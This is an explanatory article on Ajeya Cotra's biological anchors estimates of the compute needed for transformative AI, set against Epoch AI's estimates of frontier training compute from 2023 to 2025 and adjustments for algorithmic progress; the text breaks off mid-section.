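# Training compute of frontier AI models, 2023 to 2025, against the biological anchors estimates

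## What did the biological anchors report say training transformative AI would take?

To train an AI model, a computer repeatedly runs data through it, measures the error in its output, and adjusts its internal numbers (parameters) to reduce that error. Researchers count this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such operations per second. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, excluding the FLOP used to run it afterwards. Because the totals are huge, researchers write 1e24 for a 1 followed by 24 zeros and compare totals in orders of magnitude (OOM), each a factor of ten.

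In July 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released a draft report titled *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). It estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra based her estimates on how fast the brain computes, how long a person takes to grow up, how much information the genome holds, and how much computing all the nervous systems in evolutionary history have done. Her six hypotheses have central estimates from about 1e27 to about 1e41 FLOP. The largest training run of 2019, for the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, used about 1e23 FLOP.

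Forecasters have relied on the draft ever since. In a 2023 survey on AI timelines, the draft was the second most cited source that people deferred to, after their own "inside view", according to Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*.

### What Cotra estimated

Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) by its effect on the world and leaves open how it works. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she described it as AI that makes economic growth about ten times faster, so an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half. Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* puts the same threshold at growth in gross world product of roughly 20 to 30% a year.

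It is hard to estimate how much training compute an economic effect would require, so Cotra estimates the compute needed to train a single model that would bring about transformative economic growth if people ran many copies of it. She pictures a model whose abilities overlap a good deal with a human worker's, though it is superhuman at some tasks and lacks some human abilities. This proxy can err in either direction. A collection of specialised models might transform the economy before any single model could, or a shortage of suitable training data or environments might delay transformative AI even after the compute had become affordable.

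Her figures estimate the least compute needed to train TAI with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. This does not mean that the training run could have started that year. In the version of the condition that Open Philanthropy later used for a study of takeoff speeds, experts from 2020 receive the hardware and then have about two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run. Cotra expected better algorithms to reduce the requirement over time. She combined this with falling hardware prices and growing budgets to reach a median date for TAI of around 2050, which, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), she moved to around 2040 in a 2022 update. These dates depend on economic guesses as well as biology, but the FLOP requirements behind them can be compared with later training runs, which are measured in the same unit.

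### A model ten times the brain

All six hypotheses depend, directly or indirectly, on how fast the brain computes. Cotra's central figure is 1e15 FLOP/s, from an investigation by her colleague Joe Carlsmith. The brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP. There are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so processing inside neurons does not change the total much unless it takes an extraordinary amount of computation. Many people doubt that neurons add so little and suspect the brain does more computation than this estimate, and Cotra allows a couple of orders of magnitude of uncertainty.

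The biological anchors report then estimates that a transformative model would need 1e16 FLOP/s to run, ten times its estimate for the human brain. Such a model could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might lower the requirement by an order of magnitude. But human-made things tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than what evolution produced, so the report's net adjustment is one order of magnitude upwards. For example, cameras are bulkier than eyes and see less, and solar panels convert sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to make.

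The unit here is FLOP per subjective second, because a model can run much faster or slower than a person. A subjective second is the time a model takes to do as much thinking or reading as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to process three or four words, an example Epoch AI, a research group, quotes from Cotra in its 2022 summary of the framework.

Cotra estimates the model's size from its speed. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per input, and she expects a model working at human pace to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Multiplying the two gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, so a model running at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would have 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. She settles on a ratio of about 30, which gives a central estimate of 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

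### The training formula

Three of the six hypotheses, which Cotra calls the neural network hypotheses, share one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's speed, about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, and P is its parameter count, about 3e14. H is the effective horizon length, measured in subjective seconds per data point. K and α describe how much data a model of a given size needs. Cotra's worked example uses a K of about 1,700 and an α of about 0.8. She told Filan that her main source for the scaling was a 2020 study of language models by Kaplan and colleagues.

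F × H is the compute needed for one data point, where F is how fast the model computes and H is how long it must run to produce something worth learning from. K × P^α is the number of data points, which comes to about 6.5e14 for a model with 3e14 parameters, or roughly two per parameter. A model with 1e11 parameters would need about eleven per parameter, because an α below 1 means that data needs grow more slowly than the parameter count.

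Cotra tries the formula on a small case, a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She supposes one subjective hour per data point and a brain between a bee's and a mouse's, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. That comes to about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at her 2020 prices, which in her view made it unsurprising that nobody had done it. (The line of arithmetic in her text has 1e11 where the parameter count belongs, but only 3e9 gives the printed answer.)

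Cotra includes no term for the compute needed to run an environment, such as a simulated world, for a model that learns by acting. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a critic quotes her explicit statement of this omission and is not satisfied by her argument that it does not matter. The omission is harmless for a model learning from text, but it could be serious for one that has to live through simulated years among other agents.

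### Effective horizon length

H, the effective horizon length, is how many subjective seconds of experience it takes during training to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra names H as her largest source of uncertainty.

In the interview, she gives examples of how long a data point can last. A language model predicts the next word and gets feedback at once, so a data point lasts a fraction of a second. A StarCraft model may play for ten minutes and get only a win or a loss as feedback. A student may work on a problem for an hour before checking the answer in the back of the book. An animal lives for years, and the only feedback is whether it reproduced. If all four learners ran at the same speed and needed the same number of data points, the computation needed for training would still differ by a factor of hundreds of millions.

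Noise is a separate problem from long horizons. An image classifier that was told only half the time whether it was right would need more images, but it could process them all in parallel. A long horizon adds waiting time, since testing whether a robot can make coffee takes as long as making the coffee. Cotra was willing to assume that existing models already reflect typical amounts of noise, but not typical horizons, because horizons seemed to be growing. The Atari-playing systems of 2015 took about 7 seconds of future reward into account, while the StarCraft and Dota systems of around 2020 took several minutes into account.

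The horizon H can also differ from the length of the task. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system learned to beat strong human players with a horizon of about 2 minutes, largely because its quick tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

The argument that transformative AI would need a long training horizon, H, starts from how slowly machines learn. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens of text, about 3,000 years of reading at human speed, and was still much less useful than a person at almost any language-based job. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft. Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and she doubts that researchers can write down an algorithm that efficient. Training would have to discover it, which is called meta-learning. Evolution discovered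 ours by testing brains over whole generations, each lasting months or years. If there is no quicker way to tell a good learner from a slightly better one, H would also be months or years long.

Several shortcuts might reduce the compute needed to train a model on long tasks. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to success later. A model can learn short pieces of reasoning and chain them together. What it learns on short problems may carry over to long ones, and the long-range part of a skill may be simple enough to learn from few examples. Some researchers also told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next would take nearly all the training compute. Cotra expected a good deal of useful work, such as customer service calls and routine code, to need only short horizons. It is unclear whether that work would add up to tenfold growth.

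A toy calculation of hers shows how much depends on this. It assigns a fixed share of the training data to skills that play out over one second, the same share of the remainder to skills ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody had a measurement that favoured either figure.

### The formula at three horizons

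Cotra splits the range into three equal stretches of 3 OOM and treats each as a hypothesis. Within each stretch her distribution is log-uniform, so that a horizon of 1 to 10 seconds is as likely as one of 10 to 100. With the other inputs at their central values, every subjective second of horizon adds about 6.5e30 FLOP to the bill:

| Hypothesis | Range of H | Median H | Formula at central values | Cotra's median |
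|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2e32 FLOP | 1e31 FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 2e35 FLOP | 3e34 FLOP |
| Long horizon | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 2e38 FLOP | 1e38 FLOP |

(Cotra's text starts the long range at 8.8 hours, evidently a slip. Epoch AI has 1e6 seconds, the only value that fits both the 3 OOM and the one-year median.)

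The last two columns differ by up to a factor of 20 because Cotra combined probability distributions for the inputs and took the median of the result, rather than multiplying central values. The median of a product can differ from the product of the medians when the inputs are skewed or correlated, and these inputs are correlated. A model with a higher F also has a higher P and therefore needs more data, so raising F by one OOM adds nearly two OOM of training compute. The result is even more sensitive to the exponent α. With P at 3e14, lowering α from 0.8 to 0.7 divides the answer by 28, which alone would reduce the short-horizon figure from 2e32 to about 7e30.

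That cannot be the full explanation. Only H changes from row to row, so the three medians should be 3 OOM apart, as the products are, but Cotra's are about 3.5 OOM apart. Rounding is the most likely cause. Epoch AI's summary centres the short and long hypotheses on 1e32 and 1e37, each an OOM away from Cotra's text. All of these medians are best treated as accurate to within about an OOM.

Hilton and colleagues (2023) later tested parts of the formula on models that learn by trial and error. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, they trained agents of many sizes on Dota 2, a set of simple video games, and a toy task of recognising handwritten digits. A power law related the best model size to the available compute. The exponents ranged from about 0.4 to 0.8, equivalent to an α of 1.5 down to 0.25 in Cotra's notation, though the researchers warn against taking the exact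 values literally. The multiplier in front of the power law varied far more. Dota 2 and the digit task had similar exponents, but a model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2. Something like Cotra's H, a factor that differs enormously between tasks, therefore seems to exist.

The researchers also varied the horizon in the digit task. The agent saw a new digit at each time step, and a single setting controlled how many future steps it counted rewards over. The number of examples needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. As a comment in the discussion of the paper, *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, points out, this means that longer horizons increase the number of examples needed by less than simple proportionality would. But the toy task leaves out sparse rewards and exploration, which could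 raise that number.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), however, argues against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments, and the long-horizon hypothesis relies on such a law holding in environments that nobody has built. In Epoch AI's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a researcher tentatively concludes that horizon length cannot be used in practice to estimate the compute for TAI, because it is too hard to measure and because techniques such as curriculum learning, where a model moves from easy problems to hard ones, save compute in ways the formula does not capture. If that is right, the three horizon hypotheses are better read as three positions on a scale from low to high compute than as predictions one could derive from a given task.

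### Lifetime, genome and evolution

The lifetime hypothesis is that training a transformative model might take about as much computation as a human brain performs between infancy and peak productivity, so it doesn't depend on model size. A brain performing 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, about 32 years, does 1e24 FLOP. Cotra shifts this up by about 3 orders of magnitude (OOM), to 1e27, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary. One reason for the shift is that existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets: GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Another is that babies may be born with knowledge about faces, objects and language that a model has to learn. A third is that training a model is more like manufacturing a product than running it. Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's advisers, compared human technologies with natural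 ones and found that the human products cost 3 to 5 OOM more to make but took only 1 to 3 OOM more energy to run. A further adjustment, for levels of compute that companies could already afford, brought the median to about 1e28.

For the genome hypothesis Cotra returns to the formula and changes P. The human genome holds about 7.5e8 bytes, and evolution searched over genomes, which are compact, instead of over every possible wiring of a brain. So she keeps F at 1e16, sets P to 7.5e8, and takes a horizon of one to 32 years, averaging about five. Her median is 3e33 FLOP. (Central values give about 4e34, an overshoot again.)

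Taken literally, the hypothesis requires a model that performs over ten million FLOP per parameter every subjective second, and Cotra did not believe researchers could design one in a few years. She found a looser reading more plausible, in which the model is an ordinary neural network and the genome indicates only how many of its data points need to be long. She still doubted this version, because it implied that the game-learning model from her earlier example would have cost a couple of million dollars instead of $200 million, and people had tried such things without success.

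The evolution hypothesis sets the upper end. It estimates the computation done by nervous systems since animals with neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 1e16 seconds. Cotra treats the nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor and assumes 1e21 individuals at 1e4 FLOP/s each. That makes 1e25 FLOP/s at any moment, compared with about 7e24 for all living humans together, and 1e41 FLOP over the whole period. Cotra saw ways to improve on evolution, such as smaller populations and cleaner signals of fitness, but did not lower the estimate, partly to offset things she had not counted, such as the evolution of whatever came before neurons. She admits this is "an easy fudge".

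Ahuja and Schmidt checked Cotra's estimate by converting the sunlight reaching the Earth into FLOP, using the rate at which a human body, or alternatively a human brain, turns energy into computation. Their upper bounds are 2e40 and 6e40 FLOP, a little under Cotra's median. Their work is also a draft. An upper bound below the estimate is evidence against the estimate, but the gap is less than one OOM, and the framework's hypotheses are 13 OOM apart.

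### Weights and widths

To combine the hypotheses, Cotra gave each a probability of being roughly right about the minimum compute required:

| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median, 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32, plus about 3 OOM | 1e28 FLOP (1e27 before adjustment) | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 1e31 FLOP | 20% |
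| Genome | Brain-speed model, as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3e33 FLOP | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback within hours or days | 3e34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-scale network, feedback over months or years | 1e38 FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 FLOP | 10% |
| None of them | More compute than evolution used | no estimate | 10% |

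Cotra calls the long-horizon hypothesis the "naive default" because it assumes today's methods with no shortcuts. Her weights add up to an 80% chance that this much compute or less would be enough, though she could see how someone might say a third. She gave medium horizons the most weight because she expected shortcuts to cut a horizon of months by a factor of a few hundred, and found a factor of a million harder to believe. The last 10% covers the chance that no amount of compute on this scale would be enough with 2020 methods. She kept that number low because machines had already matched some animal skills with far less compute than evolution used. By her estimate, all of AlphaStar's training used less compute than one second of evolutionary history, which under the evolution hypothesis should have produced something like a very early jellyfish.

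Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise and drew nearly all the criticism. Some readers thought the compute in the lifetime hypothesis would be enough, while others thought training would take as much as the evolution hypothesis. She says that her initial equal weights gave much the same median date for TAI as the weights she later chose, but a different chance of TAI within five or ten years, because that chance depends heavily on the hypotheses that require the least compute.

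Each row of the table gives the middle of a wide range. This range, called the hypothesis's requirement band, covers the training compute that would be enough for TAI, with 2020 algorithms, if the hypothesis were true. For the three horizon hypotheses, H alone contributes 3 OOM. Model size adds up to about 3 OOM on either side, and it counts nearly twice because bigger models need more data as well as more compute per data point. The genome band is narrower, mainly because the size of the genome is undisputed. For the lifetime and evolution hypotheses, Cotra multiplies the biological figure by a distribution with a standard deviation of about 5 OOM, with the long tail running upwards from the lifetime figure and downwards from the evolution figure. Her overall estimate spans about 22 OOM.

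The bands overlap heavily because neighbouring medians are only 1 to 3.5 OOM apart. A training run of 1e31 FLOP would be at the middle of the short-horizon band and also well inside the lifetime band. The overlap also makes it hard to summarise the report in one number. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes 1e36.5 FLOP from Cotra as a rough central requirement, with a range from 1e33 to 1e41. That centre is about 2 OOM above the median of the hypothesis she thought most likely. The bottom of the range is above the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, which she together gave a quarter of the weight.

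## How much compute went into training frontier models from 2023 to 2025?

The companies that train the largest models seldom publish how much compute they used, so most available figures are outside estimates by Epoch AI, whose public database covers more than 3,500 models. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run grew from about 2e25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 5e26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025.

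### Counting chips and counting tokens

One method starts from the hardware:

Training FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed used for training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest waiting for data from memory or from each other. Developers rarely disclose utilisation, but NVIDIA reported 41 to 42% for its Nemotron-4 340B model. It trained the model on up to 6,144 of its H100 chips, each with a peak of 9.89e14 FLOP/s. The utilisation figure appears in the notes to *Compute-intensive models*, an older table from Epoch AI's database.

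Epoch AI used the hardware method to estimate that GPT-4's training took 2.1e25 FLOP. It started from 25,000 A100s, an earlier NVIDIA chip with a peak of about 3e14 FLOP/s, for a combined peak of 7.5e18 FLOP/s. If utilisation was about a third, the chips would have needed about 97 days to reach that total.

The other method starts from the model and its data:

Training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × tokens

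A token is a word or part of a word. To process one, a model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how each parameter contributed to the error takes about 4 more, for a total of about 6. The formula counts active parameters because many recent models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a small part of the network for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters on every token, so the formula gives 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8e25 FLOP, the same figure Meta published.

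The Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed everything the token method needs in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, activates 37 billion of them for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7e10 × 1.48e13 = 3.3e24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was about a sixth of GPT-4's. Mistakenly using all 671 billion of its parameters in the calculation would give 6e25 FLOP, well above GPT-4's figure.

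DeepSeek also disclosed enough about its hardware to check this. It used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA built for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, so 14.8 trillion took 2.664 million, matching DeepSeek's figure for pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text). Dividing 3.3e24 FLOP by that many chip-hours gives 3.4e14 FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the H100's peak. This is plausible and a little below NVIDIA's own utilisation, so the two methods agree. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, though, for which the chip's peak is twice as high. Measured against that peak, its utilisation was only about 17%.

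If a developer discloses neither its hardware nor its data, Epoch AI estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute it knows. It uses the curve to convert the undisclosed model's score into a compute estimate, then takes the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI left out models of known compute one at a time and estimated their compute the same way. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method overestimated DeepSeek-V2 at 4.6e24 FLOP, when the actual figure was 1.0e24, and underestimated the largest Llama 3 model at 2.6e25, when the actual figure was 3.8e25.

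These benchmark-derived figures depend on an assumed relationship between compute and capability, so they are not independent evidence of that relationship. They also tend to be too high for newer models, because better algorithms raise scores without extra compute. Epoch AI does not apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

### The estimates

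The table lists Epoch AI's figures for the most relevant training runs, with GPT-3 as the 2020 baseline. The figures for the 2025 models come from a June 2026 copy of the top entries in Epoch's database, which a data-centre tracking site published in *Power & grid demand*. The copy rounds exponents to one decimal place, so its figures are accurate to within about 10%.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Basis |
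|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3e23 | High | Token method: 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | Speculative | 25,000 A100s and the length of the run |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5e25 | Speculative | Benchmark scores, plus guesses about the hardware |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.2e26 (earlier 4.6e26) | Confident | 100,000 H100s, time in training, xAI's comparisons with older models |
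| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 4e26 (earlier 6.4e25) | Low | Earlier figure from benchmark scores; later one probably from hardware |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5e26 | Depends on Grok 3 | Grok 3's figures and an assumed scale-up |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6e25 | Low | Indirect; OpenAI disclosed no inputs |

Epoch AI labels a training compute estimate "Confident" if it trusts the figure to within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" if within 10, and "Speculative" if within 30. It labels GPT-4's estimate "Speculative", but the 90% interval in that entry is narrower, from 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP. Even a factor of 30 is only about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which is small compared with the 13 orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest medians.

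Epoch AI first estimated GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4e25 FLOP from its benchmark scores. Its later figure is about six times higher, a larger error than the factor of 5 at the edge of the method's 90% range in testing. The method infers size from scores, so it underestimates models that score poorly for their size, as GPT-4.5 did. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the GPT-4.5 run lasted 90 to 165 days, which suggests that the later figure is based on hardware. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by the analyst tmychow, puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2e26 FLOP, half of Epoch AI's later figure.

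The estimate for Grok 3, by contrast, fell. The original 4.6e26 FLOP was based partly on xAI's statement that Grok 3 used around 15 times the compute of Grok 2, and Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3e25. A multiple of ten would give 3e26, close to the revised value. On 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, training would take about four and a half months to reach the old figure and about three to reach the new one.

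This uncertainty carries over to Grok 4's total, because Epoch AI scales up from Grok 3 to estimate that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. A total of 5e26 FLOP in that many hours would require the chips to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak, well above what NVIDIA and DeepSeek achieved. At 40%, the same hours yield 3.5e26 FLOP. xAI could have reached the higher total by training with 8-bit arithmetic, but 5e26 seems to be in the upper part of the range rather than the middle.

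### Growth since 2020

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The endpoints in the table give a slightly lower rate. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out five years later, which is a little over 4x a year. From GPT-4 to Grok 4 the rate is just under 4x. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay looking back at Cotra's forecast, uses 3.6x a year for physical compute, also from Epoch AI's data. The difference between 3.6x and 5x matters little over two years but compounds to a factor of five over five years.

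The trend is less clear after mid-2025. If training compute had kept growing 5x a year from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 3e27 FLOP by September 2026, but Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known model that month. Either a company has trained a much larger model without disclosing it, or growth has slowed.

Training compute also grew much more slowly among the best models than among the biggest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used slightly more compute than Gemini Ultra and did not clearly beat the best models from rival companies.

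Training at GPT-4's scale spread quickly. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed had used at least 1e25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks. It listed another 22 that might also have reached that level. Epoch AI calls nine of the 33 estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative, and eight of the speculative ones give no figure. The "high-precision" label overstates the certainty of some estimates. The one for ByteDance's Doubao-pro, for example, uses the token method, but both its parameter count and its token count are guesses.

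Models have been slower to pass the next threshold, 1e26 FLOP. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated above it, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The June 2026 copy of its database lists three. Claude Opus 4, which Epoch AI had earlier speculatively estimated at 1.5e26 FLOP, is not among the top models in that copy, so stricter record-keeping may explain part of the shortfall.

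### What the totals leave out

A figure for training compute covers the final run, but it is not always obvious where that run begins and ends. DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours include 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer documents, and 5,000 for post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Leaving out post-training would barely change that total. Until September 2024, most language models had a similar balance, with about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training.

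The token method undercounts the training compute of reasoning models because it leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 implied, somewhat ambiguously, that the company had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If so, a token count of the pre-training data would miss half the run's compute.

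Distillation and synthetic data raise a different problem, because a company can use a large model to write training examples for a smaller one. Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's compute belongs in the smaller one's total, but leaves the question open. Its database has separate fields for post-training compute and for the compute behind distilled or synthetic data, according to the field list in DataHub's *API Access*. DeepSeek did something similar when it transferred reasoning ability to DeepSeek-V3 from a model in its R1 series, and the 3.3e24 FLOP figure excludes the compute that went into the R1 model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has publicly denied that a larger model played any part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

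A comparison with Cotra should include the larger model's compute, because her hypotheses concern the least compute that would produce a given ability. If a small model gets its ability from a large one, nobody could have trained the small one without first training the large one.

Developers also use compute for failed runs and experiments. DeepSeek excludes its earlier research and test runs from its total. Its final run wasted little compute, since DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier version after an error. Using media reports, Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute that year. Epoch AI guesses that GPT-4.5, the company's largest run, cost a little under $500 million, or perhaps a tenth of that budget. A March 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's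 *Our latest work* reached a similar conclusion from the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

Leaving out experiments matters little here, because Cotra's estimates assume that researchers have several years to experiment before the training run whose compute she estimates. The published totals therefore match her definition most closely for models from 2023 and 2024, and are too low for some later models. Totals that omit reinforcement learning are probably too low by a factor of two or three. For distilled models, totals that omit the larger model's training could be too low by a factor of ten or more, since the larger model may have used ten times as much compute as the smaller one.

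### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the exception in the table. Each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and another increase of that size would have taken GPT-5 to about 1e27 FLOP, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 6e25 FLOP, three times as much as GPT-4 and less than a sixth as much as GPT-4.5.

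Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. The reinforcement learning methods that appeared around September 2024 made extra post-training unusually productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustrative example, a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million spent on the new post-training methods. The saving varies with the benchmark, and Epoch AI had little data to estimate it from.

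OpenAI could still have used more compute, either by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself or by post-training a smaller model until the total matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks it had neither the time nor the experimental compute. Each attempt at post-training takes longer on a bigger model, the methods needed a lot of trial and error, and good training problems take time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw it as a disaster that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a big model into a small one.

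This account of GPT-5's training compute is inferred from outside OpenAI, which has not published how that compute divides between pre-training and post-training. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's research compute budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, so it would soon make up most of a run's cost. Further gains would then require larger runs again. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, but noted that a shortage of good data or training environments might prevent this.

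### Cotra's forecast for 2025

Cotra's spreadsheet forecasts the same quantity that Epoch AI measures. She assumed that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars and that a dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP, which gives 4e26 FLOP. Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP, is about 25% above that forecast, and the lower figure of 3.5e26 is about 13% below it.

The match is partly luck, because one error offset the other. Grok 4's $490 million is about $400 million in 2020 dollars, so xAI spent less than half of what Cotra expected the leader to spend. But each of those dollars bought about 1.2e18 FLOP, three times her figure (or twice, on the lower reading). Still, both forecasts were within a factor of three, five years ahead, even though the largest runs had grown about a thousandfold in the meantime. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also finds her close on spending and hardware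 prices, and attributes the main error to her forecast of algorithmic progress. The essay notes that she left out the lengthening of training runs, but this hardly affects the 2025 figure because the spending already includes the extra cost of longer runs.

Cotra's forecast and the trend diverge after 2025. In her spreadsheet, spending on the largest run doubles every two years and the price of compute halves every two and a half, so compute grows about 1.9x a year. In Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the cost alone of large training runs grows 2.4x a year. If compute kept growing at 5x a year, the largest run of 2028 would use about 6e28 FLOP, against less than 3e27 in Cotra's projection. Her physical compute forecast was good for its starting year, the only year for which it can be tested so far.

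### Closed models of 2026

There is no public estimate of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026. In July 2026 Epoch AI described recent frontier training as taking around 1e26 operations but named no model. It has ranked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, first on its capabilities index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but its *Data Insights* entries from September 2026 onwards give no training compute for either. The newest model near the top of the June 2026 copy of its database is Composer 2.5, from the coding-tool company Cursor, at about 4e25 FLOP, a twelfth of Grok 4's total. Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5 therefore remains unchecked, and the largest measured run to compare with Cotra's hypotheses is still one from July 2025.

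## How much should those figures be raised for better algorithms?

Cotra's requirements assume 2020 methods, which developers have improved on every year since. Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP is therefore too low a figure to compare directly with her bands. A fair comparison needs an estimate of how much compute 2020 methods would have needed to match Grok 4.

Researchers measure the improvement as algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If that compute falls by a factor g every year, then

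C2020 = C × g^(years since 2020)

where C is the model's training compute and C2020 is its 2020-equivalent compute, which many researchers call effective compute. GPT-4 came out 2.7 years after Cotra's draft of July 2020. If g is 3, the multiplier is 3^2.7, or about 19, and GPT-4's 2.1e25 FLOP become about 4e26. Cotra's own model makes the same adjustment from the other side. It lowers the requirements each year and leaves training compute as it is.

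*The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, explains algorithmic progress with a graph of model capability against the logarithm of training compute. Models trained by one recipe fall roughly on a rising line. A better recipe reaches the same capability with less compute, which moves the line to the left, and the distance it moves is the efficiency gain. The formula assumes that the line moves equally far at every scale of compute and equally fast every year, and there is evidence against both assumptions. It also defines 2020-equivalent compute by performance, which limits what performance can later show about Cotra's requirements.

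### What Cotra assumed

Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained six image classifiers that had led the field between 2012 and 2019, each until it did as well as AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012, on a standard set of labelled photographs. The 2019 network, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. The compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months, which makes g about 1.7.

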